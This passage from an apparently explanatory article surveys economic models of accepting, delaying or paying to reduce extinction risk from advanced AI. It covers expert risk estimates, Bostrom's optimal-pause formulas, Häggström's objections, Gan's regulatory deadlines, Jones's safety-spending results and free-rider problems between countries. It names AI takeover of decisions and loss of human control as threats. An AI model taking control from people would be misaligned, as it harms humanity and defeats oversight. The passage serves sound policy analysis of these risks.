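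| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | No | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Above 95% | No | No |

For risk estimates between the expert survey's and Bengio's, the decision depends on whether AI will lengthen lives and whether longer lives should count as Jones counts them. Harsimony finds a median of 25% in a similar collection of estimates, below three of the four cutoffs in that post.

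The comparison probably makes adoption look too attractive, because Jones's p is the risk if society adopts the AI, while many of these estimates also allow for the chance that nobody builds it. The Metaculus figure, from March 2026, covers extinction or near-extinction by 2100. If forecasters thought there was only a 50% chance of such an AI by then, their 3% would imply a 6% risk once it arrived, and the planner with γ = 2 would refuse it if growth were the only benefit. Metaculus forecasters also have little reason to predict extinction, since nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

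Growiec and Prettner break the probability into four steps: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over the important decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if they do not, whether they go wrong later in a way that people cannot correct. As an illustration, they give each step a probability of one half, which produces an overall risk of 19%, close to Bengio's estimate. But once the AI has arrived, the risk in this example is 37.5%, too high for the planner with γ = 2 even if survivors would live for 200 years.

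## Delay, safety spending and who decides

In both of Jones's models, society either uses a dangerous AI or does without it, and nobody can make it safer. In practice, society can wait while researchers work on reducing the danger, and it can fund more of that research. Both options lower the risk worth taking today, because using the AI now may be better than never using it but worse than using it after more safety research.

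### What waiting costs and what it gains

Each year without the AI, people miss out on faster growth, and some die of diseases it might have cured. In return, the AI may be safer when it arrives. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a formula for this trade-off, which says to launch once the extinction risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r)

Here m0 and m1 are a person's yearly risk of death without and with the AI, ρ is the discount rate, and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the extinction risk. The numerator is the extra chance of dying during a year's wait. The denominator is larger when research is faster, because a year's wait then reduces the extinction risk by more.

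Suppose someone discounts their future at 1% a year, and the AI would cut their yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%. If research doesn't reduce the existential risk, r is zero and the formula gives a cutoff of 25%, the same as in Jones's second model. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the cutoff falls to 4%, and a person facing a 25% risk today should then wait 17 years.

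The same rate of progress also lowers the cutoff for an AI that only makes people richer, from 4.9% to 1.6% with γ = 2 and 10% growth. Jones's cutoffs are therefore the highest risks worth taking if society will never have a better option.

Houlden adds a six-month pause to his version of Jones's first model. The economy grows at 2% without AI and 30% with it, but the AI carries an annual risk of 1%, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare by at most 3.27%, and when it does harm, it lowers welfare by around 0.4%. It helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. A planner with a low γ runs the AI for much longer, and so benefits from the lower annual risk for many more years.

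Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but those figures are unreliable. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had produced local instead of global optima, and that some pauses are worthwhile in the corrected calculation. He points out that waiting does not by itself reduce the risk. The cuts of 5% and 10% are assumptions about what researchers would achieve in six months.

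### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97.1%. Even if the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33.3%.

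When waiting is possible, the best delay depends on today's risk and on how quickly research reduces it:

| Risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

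The optimal delay is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom concludes that modest delays are usually best, though the results can change a lot with the assumptions. With a 50% risk and 1% progress a year, it is best to launch now. If the future is discounted at 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after AI is also assumed to be twice as good, launching now is best again.

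Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause, counted from the day the system is ready, is then under four months if the risk starts at 5% and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom therefore advises developing the AI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best launch date depends on the results, and developers should launch sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly.

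### Häggström's objection

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position reckless. One of his complaints is that the analysis leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves future generations to later work, but Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

The omission greatly affects the result. For a planner who cares equally about people whenever they live, waiting does far less harm, because births replace the people who die in the meantime. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

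Häggström also doubts that living people want what the calculation assumes. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. Bostrom's models allow for this by giving extra years diminishing value, which lengthens the waits somewhat. His concession also counts against the risk of up to 50% that Jones's model can justify for a doubled lifespan.

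Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy, but the paper ends with practical advice, and a good outcome on average is not enough to justify gambling with everyone's life.

### Pacing without knowing how well research works

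Most of Bostrom's models assume that the planner knows how fast research will reduce the risk, but a government would have to write its rules without knowing this. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what a regulator could still promise under that uncertainty.

Gan's regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also wants no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late, to keep a rival from taking the lead. The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the critical period of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe.

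To meet the cap, safety research must make the final system 57 times less dangerous. Even with all of a lab's computing power, that would take 17 months if research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is only 57% as productive, it would take 30 months, the most the deadline allows. If it is any less productive than that, no rule can meet both the cap and the deadline.

Gan finds a policy that comes close to this limit. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development plan. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab gives the rest to safety. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If losing control meant extinction,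 8% would still be too high for Jones's planner with γ = 2 unless the AI also lengthened lives.

Gan's results also qualify Bostrom's advice to pause late. If research is equally productive throughout, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, when it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting in the tenth month is clearly better only if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless later. Even then, the probability of catastrophe is only slightly lower, at 27% instead of 30%. These figures follow from one scenario's assumptions and are not estimates. Gan also treats the rival only as a deadline and assumes that the lab obeys the rules.

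### How much to pay for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. The most that people would pay to remove a risk is the size of the risk times the value of a life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). However, people can spread the cost over a decade or two, and the spending protects all their remaining years. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

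How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, a one-time extinction risk of 1% arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. When the risk arrives, an average person who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. The planner spends on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. This means spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

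| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Planner also counts one future generation | 29.5 |

Risk aversion strongly influenced the results of the 2023 paper but hardly matters here. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best level of safety spending is about 18% of GDP for γ = 1, 16% for γ = 2 and 14% for γ = 3. The planner now weighs lives against the consumption people give up today, and the value of enormous future wealth does not enter the calculation. Two people who disagree about whether AI is worth the risk could therefore agree on a safety budget.

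Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk (between 0% and 2%), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. On average, the best spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The zeros come from runs in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. As an approximation, the planner spends nothing if

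(share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years) × (willingness to pay, in years of GDP) < 1

In the baseline, willingness to pay for the removable half of the risk is 0.6 years of GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the planner would spend nothing. The zeros also reflect Jones's formula for risk, in which even the first dollar of safety spending has a limited effect. If a few cheap safety measures were very effective, the planner would pay for them even when the risk was small.

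Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner would pay large amounts to reduce the risk of extinction, even if its probability is low. This remains true if utility is unbounded, although the planner may then also be willing to gamble on AI. The better life would be after AI, the more it is worth paying to survive until then. With realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer to give up AI if spending cannot eliminate the risk.

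### What governments pay to stop asteroids

The world spends far less on other extinction risks than this reasoning suggests it should. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier tests Jones's approach on asteroids, which could also kill everyone and which governments already pay to guard against.

Chevalier estimates that American asteroid defence has halved the risk of a devastating impact, at a cost generously put at $3 billion. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of dying in such an impact by about 1 in 80,000. Among 340 million people, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

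The difference is large enough to overturn Jones's result, because with his other baseline numbers the planner spends nothing on AI safety if a life is worth less than about $1.8 million. Chevalier's calculation is rough and assumes that every dollar of asteroid defence was equally effective.

The low spending is also hard to interpret. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. That suggests the low budget reflects weak political pressure more than a low value placed on life. The pressure may be even weaker for AI, because experts disagree so widely about the risk that voters cannot tell whether a government is spending enough.

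### Who decides

In practice, no planner chooses the date or the safety budget. Jones does not say who would pay, and Chevalier points out that if national governments did, each would have a reason to leave the cost to the others. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could vaccinate their own citizens first. But a country that spends money to reduce the risk of extinction from AI protects the whole world at its own expense.

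Jones's own numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose his economy consisted of several identical countries, each counting only its own citizens and taking the others' spending as given:

| Number of countries | Spending each chooses, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

With five countries, all would be better off if each spent 15.8%, but none has a reason to spend anything on its own. The result that each spends exactly zero again depends on the formula for risk, but under other formulas spending would still fall as the number of countries rose.

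Delay has the same problem. Suppose two firms are equally advanced and a year's pause by both would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. If only one pauses, the other still launches with a 5% risk, so the cautious firm loses its customers without making anyone safer. Growiec and Prettner describe a similar pressure on firms that use AI. A company might want people to keep making its important decisions, but competitors that hand those decisions to machines will be faster and cheaper.

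Chevalier fears that if the United States restrains its own AI industry, countries that need the economic gains more may respond by taking greater risks, which would be worse than free-riding. Interests also differ within countries. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want AI sooner than those who are young and comfortable.

Jones writes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", meaning effects on other people that the labs do not pay for. He thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, which means that some change could help at least one person without hurting anyone. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but does not work out an answer.

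Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator facing a firm that ignores some of the harm it may cause and may know more than the regulator does. They prove that the regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the firm may scale up its technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator does not need to know what the firm wants or how it learns. But the model has only one firm, and the cap is binding on that firm, so the cap offers no protection against a rival in another country.

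Bostrom considers how AI development could pause without a regulator. A leading firm could stop work until a competitor caught up, though in early 2026 he put any such lead at a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level as they neared a dangerous system, he suggests that both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. He warns that either side might cheat by moving the work to secret programmes, and that a pause meant to be brief could become permanent.
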